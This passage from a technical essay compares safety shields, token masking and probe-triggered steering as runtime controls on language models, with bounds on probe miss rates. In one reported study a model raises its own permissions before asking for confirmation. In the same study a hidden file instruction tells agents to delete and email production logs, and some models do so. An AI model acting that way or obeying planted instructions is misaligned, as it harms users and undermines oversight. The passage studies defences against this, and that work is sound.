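and the highest is 87%. If sending a message is safe only in a clean context, a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. After a second silent reading the lowest probability is 67%, and the shield lets the message through.

This calculation treats the two readings as independent given the state. But a probe's errors at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so its failure to fire a second time is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

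The exact set B becomes too complicated to compute after a few steps. The shield therefore uses a larger set, which it describes by a minimum and a maximum probability for each state and updates by linear programming. Enlarging the set can only remove permissions, so it does not weaken the guarantee. If every safe action keeps the system in the safe region with a probability of at least γ, then with a confidence of at least λ (here a confidence level)

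probability of staying safe for H steps ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

The confidence level accounts for the chance that the labelled data gave misleading intervals, and it must cover all the intervals together. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 readings, so it has 256 intervals. The simplest way to be 95% confident in all of them together is to require 99.98% confidence in each.

The bound falls quickly with the number of steps. In the taxiing task, with γ = 1, β = 0.95 and 20 steps, it guarantees only a 36% chance of avoiding failure, while 66% of the test runs avoided it. A supervisor that made a decision at each of 1,000 tokens would need βγ to be about 0.99999 to guarantee a 99% chance of avoiding failure over the whole reply.

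### Four case studies

Besides taxiing, Scarbro and Mangal tested a robot that must avoid obstacles in a grid, a cart that must move to keep a pole upright, and a rover that must avoid both collisions and running out of fuel. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, out of 200. Each shield that has a threshold uses the one at which it failed least often.

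| Task (states / readings) | Latest reading only | List of possible states | Single belief | Set of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (16 / 16) | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 25.5 / 21.5 |
| Obstacles (50 / 3) | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 | 16 / 52.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 |
| Pole (82 / 82) | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | Too slow |
| Rover (344 / 29) | 0 / 97.5 | Too many lists | 0 / 84 | Too slow |

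In the pole task, one reading almost identifies the state, so the simplest shield is good enough. In the obstacle task, 50 states share three readings, and shields without probabilities block nearly every action. Tracking a set of beliefs prevents more failures there than tracking a single one, but far more runs get stuck. In the taxiing task, a quarter of the runs failed even with the most careful belief-based shield. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a shield cannot recover information that the sensor never supplied.

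In the rover results, how well the shield performed depends on what counts as success. At a low threshold, the shield that used only the latest reading let 97% of runs finish safely, while 3% failed and none got stuck. If failure is unacceptable, that setting is ruled out, and most runs get stuck under the settings that remain.

The set-of-beliefs shield took 83 milliseconds per decision in the taxiing task, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for a single belief. One run of the language model took 7 to 15 milliseconds in Asadulaev's tests of masking, so such a shield would slow generation severely if it made a decision at every token, even with only 16 states. With 82 states it was impractical. A version that samples 500 beliefs takes less computation and could handle all four tasks, but it can miss the worst belief and lacks the guarantee.

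### What a probe could borrow

A developer can use the same kind of interval to state how often a probe misses. If the probe's true miss rate were p, it would detect all of 300 independent leaks with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

which is the earlier bound for 300 trials without a failure, at 95% confidence. (The two-sided intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use put the upper limit at 1.2%.) If the probe missed three of the 300, the bound would be about 2.6%.

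The 300 cases have to be separate messages, because tokens from one message are not independent. In taxiing, each position of the aircraft has its own error rate, and a probe similarly needs a separate rate for each kind of leak, such as exact figures, hints and translations. To bound the miss rate at 1% for each of five kinds, with 95% confidence that all five bounds hold, the developer needs about 460 cases of each kind without a miss.

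With such rates, a developer could trigger steering based on a probability of harm that is updated throughout the conversation, rather than on a single score. The threshold would then be a probability rather than an arbitrary number. This would improve the decision about when to steer but would not make the steering more reliable.

### When the intervention changes the error rate

Steering can invalidate an error rate measured before deployment. Suppose a probe misses 1% of leaks that state a salary outright and 41% of leaks that only hint at it. In the calibration data, 90% of the leaks are outright, so the overall miss rate is 5%. When the developer turns steering on, it suppresses outright statements more effectively than hints, and soon half of the remaining leaks are hints. The overall miss rate is now 21%, although the probe detects each kind as well as before.

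Conformal prediction guarantees only the overall error rate, and only for new cases from the same pool as the calibration cases, a condition called exchangeability. This condition is a problem for Scarbro and colleagues' taxiway example because they calibrated on images from random positions, and a shielded robot does not visit positions at random. They suggest repeatedly collecting new calibration data from the shielded system and building a new shield, but they have not investigated whether this leads to a valid guarantee. A developer could similarly recalibrate the probe's threshold on text generated with steering turned on, but each new threshold would change the text again.

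Separate error rates for each state avoid this problem because they do not depend on how often the system visits that state. In the salary example, the rates of 1% and 41% stay correct as long as the model of the system distinguishes outright statements from hints. This is the main advantage of the interval method over the conformal one.

Error rates within a state can also change in deployment, for instance when fog makes the taxiway harder to see. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals leave some room for this, but their width reflects only the limited amount of data. A change in conditions can move a rate well outside its interval, and more calibration data would narrow the interval without making it more valid in fog.

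Steering can also cause this second problem, because it changes the activations that the probe reads. The developer would have to treat "steered" and "unsteered" as different states and collect labelled cases for both, with a separate set for each steering strength in use.

### Shields for tool-using models

Designers can build shields for language model agents when the actions are tool calls. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds one for a simulated file system from the logs of a scripted agent. The shield receives only a short summary of the history, not the text. A statistical test on the logs checks whether the next summary depends on earlier summaries as well as the current one. Such dependence would mean that the summary leaves out something important.

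The same shield then supervised several live language models without any adjustment. An instruction hidden in the first file told the model to delete the production logs and email them to someone. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across models. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and the program asked the model again. This raised the task completion rate of one 3-billion-parameter model from 3.3% to 38.7%. That model tended to raise its own permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the shield blocked this, it went back and asked. The shield also kept a smaller model safe, but that model kept proposing the forbidden call and never completed the task.

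Masking can also enforce rules about the order of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) translates such rules into logical formulas and constrains the output so that the model cannot write a call that breaks them. The agents followed the rules in every test.

### Why steering is not yet a shield

The table compares the three methods. The first row explains most of the last one.

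| | Shield | Masking | Probe-triggered steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | Finite, and includes every transition that can occur | Any token can follow any text, so the specification's automaton is enough | None for how text develops under steering |
| Action set | The agent's actions, such as movements or tool calls | Tokens | Whether to steer, in which direction and how strongly |
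| Observation | The exact state, a list of possible states or a set of beliefs | Every token, exactly | A probe's score, with error rates that steering can change |
| Intervention | Removes or replaces unsafe actions | Gives forbidden tokens zero probability | Changes activations, which shifts the probabilities of all tokens |
| Guarantee | For every run of the modelled system, or a probability if the sensor makes errors | For every run, if the specification is about tokens | For some methods, where the activation ends up; for text, only a measured rate |

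A shield can treat the agent as a black box because it filters the agent's actions. Masking does this with a language model, whose actions are its tokens. In steering, the steering program chooses the actions, and the language model is the environment that responds to them. The designer therefore needs a model of how the text develops with and without steering. Shielding software does not supply such a model. For example, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the user to write one, along with the safety property.

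A finite model that is sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can happen, can be as simple as two states, "acceptable so far" and "forbidden". Steering leaves every text possible, so the model must allow a move from "acceptable so far" to "forbidden" whether or not the program steers. The winning region is then empty, and no shield exists. A more detailed model would not help as long as it is sound, because some forbidden text would remain possible from every state.

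A probabilistic model could give a weaker guarantee. Suppose a reply has ten sentences. Before each one, the program has at least a 0.95 probability of choosing correctly whether to steer, and a correct choice has at least a 0.99 probability of keeping the next sentence acceptable. Scarbro and Mangal's formula then gives a probability of at least (0.95 × 0.99)¹⁰, or about 54%, that the whole reply is acceptable.

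Even this requires the 0.99 to hold for every text that the model of the dynamics puts in the same state, not just on average in a test. Bigelow and colleagues found that enough examples in a prompt can outweigh a fixed amount of steering. A state such as "harmful request, steering on" therefore includes some texts after which steering nearly always works and others after which it nearly always fails. The only figure valid for all of them may be close to zero. The designer could split the state by the number of examples, but nobody has a complete list of the other prompt features that affect whether steering works.

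Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they have no explicit model of the dynamics. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes safety filters that work in a learned internal space and steer the robot away from unfamiliar states as well as known hazards. Such a filter might also work on a language model's activations. To make the filter a shield, the designer would also have to prove a limit on how far the language model can depart from the learned model of its dynamics, for every prompt a user might write.
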